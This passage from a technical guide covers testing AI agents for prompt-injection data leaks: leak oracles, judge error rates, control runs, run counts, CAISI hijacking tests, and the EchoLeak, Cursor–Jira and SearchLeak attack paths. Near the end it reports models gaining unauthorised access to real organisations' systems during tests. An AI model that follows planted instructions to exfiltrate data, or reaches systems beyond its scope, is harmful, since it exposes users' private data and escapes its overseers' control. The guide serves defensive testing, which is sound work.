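| Marker at a test endpoint | Whether Ben's marker arrives in Carl's test mailbox | A marker left over from an earlier run | Data that the model reworded or sent elsewhere |
| Changed system state | Whether Ben's data is now somewhere Carl can open it | A change that Dana asked for or another program made | Data that left without changing anything the tester compares |
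| Text pattern | Whether the reply contains something that looks like an address or card number | An invented value, or Carl's own data | Anything without a fixed form |
| Model as judge | Whether a language model that reads the trace thinks Carl learned something about Ben | Vague rules and unusual text | Subtle disclosures |
| Human reviewer | Whether a person who reads the trace thinks so | Vague rules | Details in long traces |

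The test endpoint gives the strongest evidence, because a unique marker can't arrive there unless the data travelled all the way from its source. Checking the system's state works better when the agent doesn't send the data to a specific recipient. In the GitHub demonstration, for example, the agent put private data in a public repository, so a tester could compare the repository before and after the run.

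Text patterns miss most leaks. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' test on 1,000 trace segments, fixed patterns raised no false alarms but caught only 8% of the leaks. Adding software that recognises names raised the share caught to 18%, while a language-model judge caught 92.6%.

Text matching can't detect some leaks because the model infers the secret instead of copying it. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), the secret can be inferred only by combining several tool results. One model inferred a person's status in the justice system this way and reported it, although the task didn't require it. An LLM judge or a human reviewer can recognise such a disclosure.

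Giving the judge the true secret helps it avoid counting an invented value as a leak. In *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), the judge must check that the agent revealed the secret's real value, and a run counts as a leak only if the judge's score reaches 9 out of 10. When the attacker instead predicts the secret from the conversation, an ordinary program compares the prediction with the real value, which guards against the same error.

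### How often judges disagree with people

Language-model judges agree with people in roughly nine out of ten cases on privacy tests. *MuPPET* (2026), which tests assistants in group conversations, reports 94.2–96.2% agreement on 103 samples from three models. *PrivacyBench* (2025) reports agreement on 93 of 100 conversations, and *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* reports 90.3%. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 92.0% of 50 tasks, but with so few tasks the true figure could be from 81.2% to 96.8%.

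These percentages don't show which way the judge errs. *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, had people review 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge was wrong on four, all false alarms. A statistical test found no statistically significant bias (p = 0.125), but it could not have found any with so few errors, because an unbiased judge's four errors would all go the same way 12.5% of the time (2 × (1/2)<sup>4</sup>).

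The judge in *CI-Work* (2026), a test of office agents, erred in the other direction. It matched the human consensus in 88% of cases, and in 38 of the 43 mismatches it missed a use of sensitive information that people had noticed. The study's leak rates are therefore probably too low.

A judge can also be much less accurate. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether assistants bring up remembered facts where they don't belong. On 52 samples, its judge found 17 of 20 problem cases (85% recall) and wrongly flagged 8 of 32 acceptable replies (68% precision). The task may be harder, because whether a remembered fact belongs in a reply is partly a matter of taste. *AgentCIScope* attributes its judge's accuracy largely to clear written rules about what the agent may share, and to requiring the judge to point to the leaked content in the trace.

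Human reviewers also disagree with each other. In *CI-Work*, pairs of reviewers gave the same answer in 84–86% of cases. *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.775 between people and 0.905 between people and the judge, where 1 is perfect. Human labels are therefore not always correct, and a second reviewer is useful for borderline cases. If reviewers often disagree, their rule is probably too vague, and the tester should rewrite it before running more tests.

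How researchers choose the cases for review also matters. Lin and colleagues checked their three-model vote on 400 requests, and the vote wrongly flagged 16 of 332 fields that the task needed, or about 5%. But all 400 requests involved over-exposure, so the check doesn't show how often the vote would flag a request that leaked nothing. The *SynChain* researchers avoided this problem by choosing runs at random, regardless of outcome.

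### Judges under attack

Judges may be less reliable on the output of attacks than on ordinary text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model produce content that its developer forbids. People labelled 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had scored as harmful, and agreed that 1,437 (22%) were harmful. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.) Four other judges, tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, did little better than chance.

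A judge may still do better than chance on a complete set of test runs. The sample left out everything that the first judge had scored as safe, including plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Whether a text is harmful is also a vaguer question than whether Carl received Ben's address.

The study's findings are more worrying for searches that run many prompts and stop at the first success. One attack in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per goal, enough that even a judge that is rarely wrong will eventually flag a harmless output. One flagged run is therefore weak evidence that the attack worked, and the researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each goal. They also found goals on which nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict, so adding judges may not help.

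### When real leaks are rare

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 tickets, 20 of which cause a real leak, and uses a judge that correctly classifies 95% of leaks and 95% of non-leaks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real leak | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| No leak | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The judge finds 19 of the 20 leaks, but only 19 of its 68 flags (28%) are real. Most of the flags are wrong because 980 cases have no leak and only 20 have one.

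A judge's published precision can therefore be misleading. The judge that El Yagoubi and colleagues tested caught 92.6% of leaks and wrongly flagged 6.2% of segments without leaks. These rates and its precision of 94.1% imply that about half of the test segments contained leaks. If only 2% had contained leaks, the same rates would have given a precision of about 23%.

The flags are still useful because a person can read 68 traces much more easily than 1,000. IMDA recommends that experts check a sample of an automatic evaluator's verdicts. The sample should include some runs that the judge passed, since the missed leak is among the passed runs.

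A second judge could do some of this work. If its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, it would remove all but two or three of the 49 false alarms and keep 18 of the 19 real leaks. But two judges are likely to misread a confusing trace in the same way, so the improvement would probably be smaller. Searching the flagged runs for a planted marker is a better second check because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

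### Control runs

Suppose Ben's marker arrives in Carl's test mailbox. The tester suspects that Carl's ticket made the assistant fetch Ben's record from the database and email it. To test other explanations, the tester does four control runs, each with one change.

| Control | What the tester changes | Expected result | False explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hostile text | Carl's ticket contains only his payment question | No marker arrives | The assistant sends Ben's data to Carl anyway |
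| No private data | Ben's record no longer contains the marker | No marker arrives | The marker came from somewhere else, such as an old note |
| Path cut | The database tool returns only Carl's record | No marker arrives | The data took another route |
| Entitled account | Ben asks for his own address | The marker arrives and the oracle raises no alarm | The oracle flags permitted deliveries too |

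If the marker arrives even without the hostile text, Carl has still received Ben's data. The exposure is real, but the ticket didn't cause it, and a filter for hostile tickets wouldn't fix it.

In the control without private data, replacing the marker is often better than deleting it, because an agent may behave differently when a field is empty, as the *GapLeak* experiments showed. If the tester changes Ben's street to a new invented name and resets everything else, the new name should arrive in place of the old one. If the old name still arrives, some of the data survived the reset.

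Cutting the path is similar to a test IMDA recommends for finding faults, in which the tester runs the application with and without one component. The rest of the application must still work after the cut. If the restricted database tool returns an error and the assistant stops, no email goes out, so the leak disappears even if the data had been leaking by a different path. The tester should therefore check that Carl still receives the answer to his payment question.

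The run from the entitled account tests whether the oracle's verdict depends on who receives the data. A rule that flags every email containing Ben's marker would also flag the email that gives Ben his own address. The flag on Carl's run then wouldn't distinguish an exposure from normal service, and the tester would have to correct the rule and reapply it to the traces.

One run of each control is not enough. Suppose Carl's ticket leaks in 5 of 20 runs with the hostile text and in none of 20 without it. If the hostile text made no difference, the five leaks could have fallen anywhere among the 40 runs, and the chance of all five falling in the first group would be about 2.4%, so the hostile text is very probably the cause. With one leak instead of five, the same calculation gives 50%, and the control provides almost no evidence.

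### How many runs are enough

If each run leaks with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one leak in *k* runs is

*1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>*

The term *(1 − p)<sup>k</sup>* is the chance that all *k* runs are clean. With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, the chance of seeing the leak at least once is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. A tester who makes 100 runs will miss such a leak more than a third of the time, and needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

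By the formula, detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. A footnote in IMDA's starter kit puts the number at roughly 10,000, which would give only 63% confidence.

When no run leaks, the tester can calculate how high the leak rate could still be. The usual limit is the leak rate *p* at which *n* independent runs would have only a 5% chance of all being clean. Solving *(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>* = 0.05 gives a limit close to 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three. Zero leaks in 60 runs still allow a leak rate of about 5%, and it takes 300 clean runs to lower the limit to 1%.

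The rule assumes that the oracle catches every leak. If it catches only 85% of them, the limit after 60 clean runs rises from about 5% to about 6%.

### Why similar runs count for less

These formulas assume independent runs with the same chance of leaking, and test runs are often not like that. Lin and colleagues tried five requests on nearly every one of 608 paths between tools, and 38.15% of the requests caused over-exposure. If every request had had that same chance, at least one of the five would have caused over-exposure on

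*1 − (1 − 0.3815)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 91%*

of the paths. The observed share was 57.07%.

The difference arises because the rate of over-exposure varied between paths. Over-exposure occurred on 347 paths, where about two thirds of the requests caused it. None of the about 1,300 requests on the other 261 paths did. Once a few requests on a path have not caused over-exposure, the chance that another similar request will cause it is much lower than the 38% average.

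The same problem affects the rule of three. Suppose the tester writes six hostile tickets, runs each one ten times, and sees no leak. If the result depended only on chance within each run, the 60 clean runs would put an upper limit of about 5% on the leak rate. But if each ticket either always works or never does, the tester has only six independent observations, and up to 39% of such tickets could still work. Running 60 tickets that really differ would give better evidence about tickets in general, while repeating one ticket 60 times is better for measuring how often that ticket leaks.

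### What repeated attacks showed in government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested repeated attacks on agents in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, in AgentDojo's simulated environments. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean a kind of indirect prompt injection that leads an agent to take harmful actions.

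CAISI picked five planted goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to emailing out the user's five largest files and then deleting them. With one attempt each, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

The rise is much smaller than the formula predicts. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. CAISI appears to have counted an attack as successful if any attempt worked, in which case about a fifth of the attacks failed all 25 times. Repetition helped only the attacks that sometimes worked.

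The average also doesn't show which goals the attacks achieved. According to CAISI, some of the five succeeded far more often than others, and stealing the user's files had a low success rate but serious consequences. For the support assistant, a tester should report separately how often a ticket obtains one payment date and how often it obtains the whole customer list.

The choice of attacks made an even larger difference than repetition. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on held-out ones. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which CAISI hadn't used to develop them.

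In a later and much larger test, outsiders wrote the attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model. With about 19,000 attempts per model on average, a success against every model would be likely even if only one attempt in 5,000 worked. The number of successes differed sharply between models.

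Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. So if a company changes models and its hostile tickets all fail on the new one, the reason may be that testers developed them against a weaker model. The company needs new tickets written for the new model to tell how much safer the application has become.

### When two success rates are comparable

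Suppose a company measures a 5% leak rate before a fix and 2% after it. The fix could explain the drop, but so could different tickets, fewer attempts per ticket or a different oracle. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must measure its own quantity accurately.

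They found that some published work on jailbreaks fails the first condition. One paper reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method could generate 392 responses for each goal and submit the most promising, whereas the older one had a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed, so the comparison doesn't show that the new method is better.

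Chouldechova and colleagues then put plain forbidden requests to a model 50 times each, with its output set to be highly random. At least one of the 50 responses succeeded for 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 elaborate methods had achieved 88% on the same model. Different judges scored the two studies, so the five-point gap may not mean much, but repetition alone clearly accounts for a large part of such results.

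The second condition fails when a judge makes different mistakes on different systems. If *r* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate is

*m = t · r + f · (1 − r)*

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems succeed 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. On the first system, the judge labels 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes. On the second, those rates are 76% and 16%. Reporting only the judge's accuracy would hide this difference, so they recommend measuring its errors separately for each system and each attack method.

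A tester who knows *t* and *f* can correct the measured rate:

*r = (m − f) / (t − f)*

For the judge that flagged 68 of 1,000 runs, *m* = 6.8%, *t* = 95% and *f* = 5%, and the formula returns the true rate of 2%. But when leaks are rare, a small error in *f* can change the estimate a lot. If the tester wrongly believed *f* was 6%, the estimate would fall to 0.9%. Estimating *f* to within one percentage point takes well over a thousand labelled clean runs, so it is usually easier to have people read the flagged traces.

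### What another tester needs to repeat the test

Someone else can't check the finding from a screenshot of a leaked address alone, so the record for the support assistant would need to contain at least the following:

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Application | Exact model version, prompt template, model settings, tools with their versions and permissions, and date of the test |
| Starting state | Test database, planted markers, saved notes and the reset procedure |
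| Input | Carl's exact ticket, how it entered the application, Dana's request and what Carl is assumed to be able to do |
| Oracle | The rule or program; for a judge, also its model version, instructions, threshold and measured error rates |
| Runs | Number planned and completed, time limits, errors and the verdict on each run |
| Evidence | Complete traces and the messages that reached the test endpoint |
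| Controls | The change made in each control and the result of every run |

Test results can depend heavily on model settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. In the jailbreak experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% across most temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. A second tester who used a lower temperature could therefore get a very different result with the same number of attempts.

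The record needs a verdict for every run, because an overall rate can't show whether ten leaks came from one ticket or from ten. Per-run verdicts also let someone else recalculate the rate under a different rule. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs lacked the detail they needed.

Testers should also record the exact version of a public test set, not just its name, because its contents can change. CAISI fixed several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and added new goals, including the theft of large amounts of user data. The modified code is public as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*. Two testers who both say they used AgentDojo may therefore have run different tests.

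Even a complete record can't guarantee that a second tester will get the same result. The provider of a commercial model may change or withdraw it without notice, and the model's output can vary between runs. Suppose the first tester saw 2 leaks in 20 runs and the second, following the record exactly, sees none in 20. If the true leak rate is 10%, 20 runs will show no leaks about 12% of the time. The second tester should read the original traces and make more runs before calling the finding a false alarm.

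## Confirming a finding in the deployed application

Suppose Carl's ticket leaked Ben's address in 5 of 20 runs on the test copy of the support assistant. This shows that the live assistant has the same fault only if it matches the test copy in everything the leak depended on.

### Differences between the test copy and the live application

A difference can work in either direction.

| Difference | How it can create an exposure in the live application | How it can remove one |
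|---|---|---|
| Model version | The live model follows a ticket that the test model ignored | The live model ignores a ticket that the test model followed |
| System prompt | The live prompt tells the assistant to put account details in every reply | The live prompt limits replies to payment questions |
| Permissions | The live database login can read every customer's record | The live login can read only the record of the customer whose ticket is open |
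| Filters | The live application lacks a mail filter that the test copy has | A live mail filter stops one customer's address from going to another |
| Approval steps | Staff have turned off confirmation to save time | Dana has to approve each email and notices Ben's address |
| Data | Real records contain passwords or gaps that the made-up ones lack | The live database doesn't store the field that leaked |

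The tester can list the steps the leak depends on and check each one in the live application. Carl's ticket form has to accept the text, the database tool has to return Ben's record, the model has to put the address in an email, and the email has to go out unblocked. The program enforces permissions the same way every time, so a few requests from a test account can show whether the database tool returns Ben's record while the assistant is answering Carl. If the tool doesn't return the record, the leak can't happen by this route, whatever the model does. If it does, the tester needs repeated runs with the live model and system prompt.

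A test that finds no leak is weaker evidence about the deployed application than a test that finds one. A leak depends on a few steps that the tester can check, but a clean result may be due to any difference between the test system and the deployed one, including a difference nobody has noticed. For example, the test database may lack the old free-text notes in which staff recorded customers' passwords.

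### EchoLeak

Outsiders usually can't build a faithful copy of another company's product, so they have to study the product itself. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security spent about three months working out how Microsoft 365 Copilot operates, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. The researchers found a way for an outsider to obtain that data, which they named EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the path:

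1. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions that the model may follow.
2. The employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email as relevant material and adds it to the model's input, which may also contain internal documents and earlier messages.
3. The model puts private data into a web address in its answer.
4. The employee's browser requests that address automatically, and the request reaches the outsider's server by way of a Microsoft service.

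The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they do have to use Copilot. According to Goldman's article, Copilot scans email in the background, whereas according to Ravia, it retrieves the email in response to a question. A tester repeating the case would need to ask that question.

In the researchers' demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email when asked about various topics. Ravia writes that the attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched. Copilot can fetch only what the employee is allowed to open, which also limits what an outsider could get. The report is evidence that the path worked, but it gives no success rate.

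Microsoft itself issued the CVE record. The copy at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Copilot that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network, and marks the report as confirmed and the fix as official. The record doesn't describe the attack path, so those details come from the researchers' account. Because Copilot is a hosted service, Microsoft could fix the flaw for everyone without customers installing anything.

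No customer is known to have lost data this way. Microsoft's advisory says nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Ravia writes that Aim knew of no affected customers. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) concludes that private disclosure prevented harm. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because Microsoft runs the service and holds the most useful logs.

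A customer's own logs might not have shown the leak. In EchoLeak, the browser's request went to a Microsoft service first, so it probably looked like ordinary traffic. In ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, the data left from the provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that such a leak could be missing from the records of the user's browser and the company's computers.

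### Cursor and Jira

An outsider's ability to use EchoLeak depended mostly on Microsoft's service. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, published in August 2025, describes an attack that depends much more on how each user has set up the application. The attack goes through Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Jira, a ticket-tracking system. Some companies copy support requests into Jira automatically, so an outsider can create a ticket by sending an email. When a developer asks Cursor to handle the ticket, the agent may read secrets from the developer's files and send them out in a web request or a comment on the ticket.

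Zenity Labs ran two tests. In one, Cursor found an access token in the project's files and sent it out. In the other, Cursor found fake cloud credentials elsewhere on the computer and prepared a request containing them. The tester had turned off auto-run, the mode in which Cursor acts without asking for approval, so the request didn't go out. Zenity Labs infers that it would have gone out with auto-run on, which is reasonable but weaker evidence than a request arriving at a test server.

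To know whether its own developers are at risk, a company has to go beyond this report and check whether they have connected Jira, whether outsiders can create tickets, and whether auto-run is on. Cursor's developers replied that this was a known issue and advised users to connect only MCP servers that read trusted content, but they didn't mention a fix.

The company also needs a complete list of the agent's tools. Snyk's scanner for toxic flows would have missed this path because it covered only user-installed MCP servers, and the attack used tools built into Cursor. Snyk then added the built-in tools to the scanner, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025).

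### Exploitable, exploited and severe

A flaw is exploitable if someone in the assumed position can use it to cause an exposure. It has been exploited if someone has done so outside a test. Its severity is how much harm it could do, usually combined with how easy it is to use. A flaw can be severe even if nobody has exploited it.

In the CVE record for EchoLeak, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded on 14 June 2025 that there had been no exploitation. It separately recorded that an attacker could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total.

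Severity ratings depend partly on judgement. The usual measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5. Both judged that an attacker needed no account and no action from the user. Microsoft also judged that the flaw affected systems beyond Copilot and let an attacker alter some data, but NVD disagreed on both points.

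In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw, which the security firm Varonis had discovered and named SearchLeak. An attacker could obtain emails and files if an employee clicked a link. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw "Critical" but gives it a CVSS score of 6.5, partly because the attack requires a click. NVD gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

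| Finding | Exploitable | Exploited | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes, until the fix | No known case | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NVD |
| Cursor and Jira | Yes, with auto-run on and outside tickets in Jira | Zenity Labs reports no case | Zenity Labs gives no score |
| SearchLeak | Yes, if the employee clicked, until the fix | No, according to Microsoft | 6.5 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NVD |

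To find out whether anyone has exploited the flaw in the support assistant, the company can search its past traces for runs in which the database tool returned a record belonging to someone other than the customer who filed the ticket. This search doesn't depend on how an attacker worded the ticket. If it finds nothing, that is good evidence that no one exploited the flaw, but only for the period the traces cover.

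### Retesting after a fix

Fixes can fail or be incomplete. Aim reported EchoLeak in January 2025. Aim's technology chief told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Aim waited until Microsoft had finished before publishing in June.

The tester should first repeat the original case. If none of 20 runs leaks after the fix, the leak rate could still be as high as about 14%, and the runs test only one ticket. The tester should then change the ticket's wording and language, the customer whose data it targets, where the text enters, and how the data could leave. Zenity Labs' first attempts against Cursor failed before a different ticket succeeded, so a company that had tried only the first ticket would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

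The trace shows what stopped the leak.

| What the trace shows | What it means |
|---|---|
| The ticket never reaches the model | A filter caught this ticket but may miss another |
| The model reads the ticket and doesn't ask for Ben's record | The model didn't follow the ticket this time, but the path is still open |
| The database tool returns Ben's record, but a filter stops the email | Ben's data still reaches the model and may leave another way |
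| The model asks for Ben's record and the database tool refuses | The program has closed the path at this tool |

Only the last result shows a restriction that doesn't depend on the ticket's wording or the model's choice. It was similarly unclear whether the patched OpenClaw versions had such a restriction, because their labels described only how the model had treated particular texts.

The model may never request Ben's record during the retest, so the trace can't show whether the database tool would block the request. The tester can check by requesting Ben's record directly from the tool, using the permissions the tool has when the application answers Carl. The tester should do the same with the other tools that could return Ben's data. The ticket tool, for example, might return an old ticket in which Ben gave his address. The data-flow analysis can help identify these tools because it lists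 the other routes to the email tool. The control runs are also worth repeating to check that Carl still gets his own payment date.

SearchLeak is a reason to retest more than the original attack route, because a retest using only the EchoLeak email would not have found it. The Next Web reports that SearchLeak combined three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search and started from a link on a genuine Microsoft address. It gave outsiders another way to obtain much the same data, a year after Microsoft had closed the first. This doesn't show that the EchoLeak fix failed, because the attack began differently.

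### After a change of model

If the company replaces the model and leaves its own code alone, some earlier results still hold and others don't.

| Earlier result | After the change |
|---|---|
| A path in the code, such as from the model's output to the function that opens files | Still holds |
| A restriction that the program enforces, such as access to one customer's record | Still holds |
| A list of dangerous tool combinations | Still holds if the agent has the same tools |
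| A data-flow summary saying that the model ignored a placeholder | The analyst has to work it out again |
| A trigger rate | The tester has to measure it again |
| A series of runs without a leak | The tester has to repeat them |

Results that don't depend on what the model writes still hold after the model is replaced. Data-flow analysis that treats the model's output as a source assumes that the output could contain anything, which is as safe for the new model as for the old one. The other results describe one model's behaviour, and models differed widely in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

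The new model may resist more hostile tickets and so leak less, but it may also leak more because it can complete long hostile tasks that the old model failed to finish. The tester should rerun the old tickets and write new ones.

A new model can also change the data flows. Some providers offer models with built-in tools, such as web search. If the company turns on one of these tools when it switches models, the analyst has to add the tool to the tool graph, even if nobody has edited the program.

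The provider may also update a hosted model even if the company changes nothing. Where the provider offers fixed versions, the company can stay on one until it has tested the next. Otherwise, it can regularly rerun a small set of cases and investigate any change in the results. An edit to the system prompt also calls for new runs, since it can change the model's behaviour as much as a new model can.

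### Keeping the test contained

A successful test on a live application can expose real data. If the tester files a ticket aimed at the whole customer list and the attack works, real customers' data leaves the company. In the live support assistant, Carl and Ben should be test accounts with made-up data, and the tester should target only Ben's record. The tester also needs a test staff account with Dana's permissions, so that the real Dana doesn't open the ticket by accident.

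Every address in the test should belong to the tester, because an invented email address may belong to a real person and an invented company may share its name with a real one. The tester should also agree on a time with the application's operators, watch the test, be able to stop it, and afterwards delete the markers and any notes the assistant saved.

Most runs should take place in the test copy, with outside network access blocked. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records.

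The network has to block outside connections, because an instruction in the prompt doesn't isolate a test. Before the first run, the tester has to check the block by trying to connect from inside the test environment. The check should cover every route out, including software downloads and MCP servers run by other firms. Anthropic also recommends telling the model which systems are in scope, which may help if the block fails. It recommends holding outside vendors to the same standard.

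Reading a sample of the records afterwards isn't enough. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and the three incidents involved only six of them. Reading a random 1% of the runs would have given about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. An automatic alert on every outside connection doesn't depend on which runs someone happens to read, and it can stop a run before it does harm. Testers also can't rely on the people affected to notice. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached when it published its account hadn't detected the activity.

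Before testing an application such as the support assistant, the tester needs permission from the company that runs it. If a test sends hostile text to a tool that another firm runs, that firm has to agree as well, or the tester has to replace the tool with a simulated one. A test with a simulated tool doesn't show how the real one would respond.
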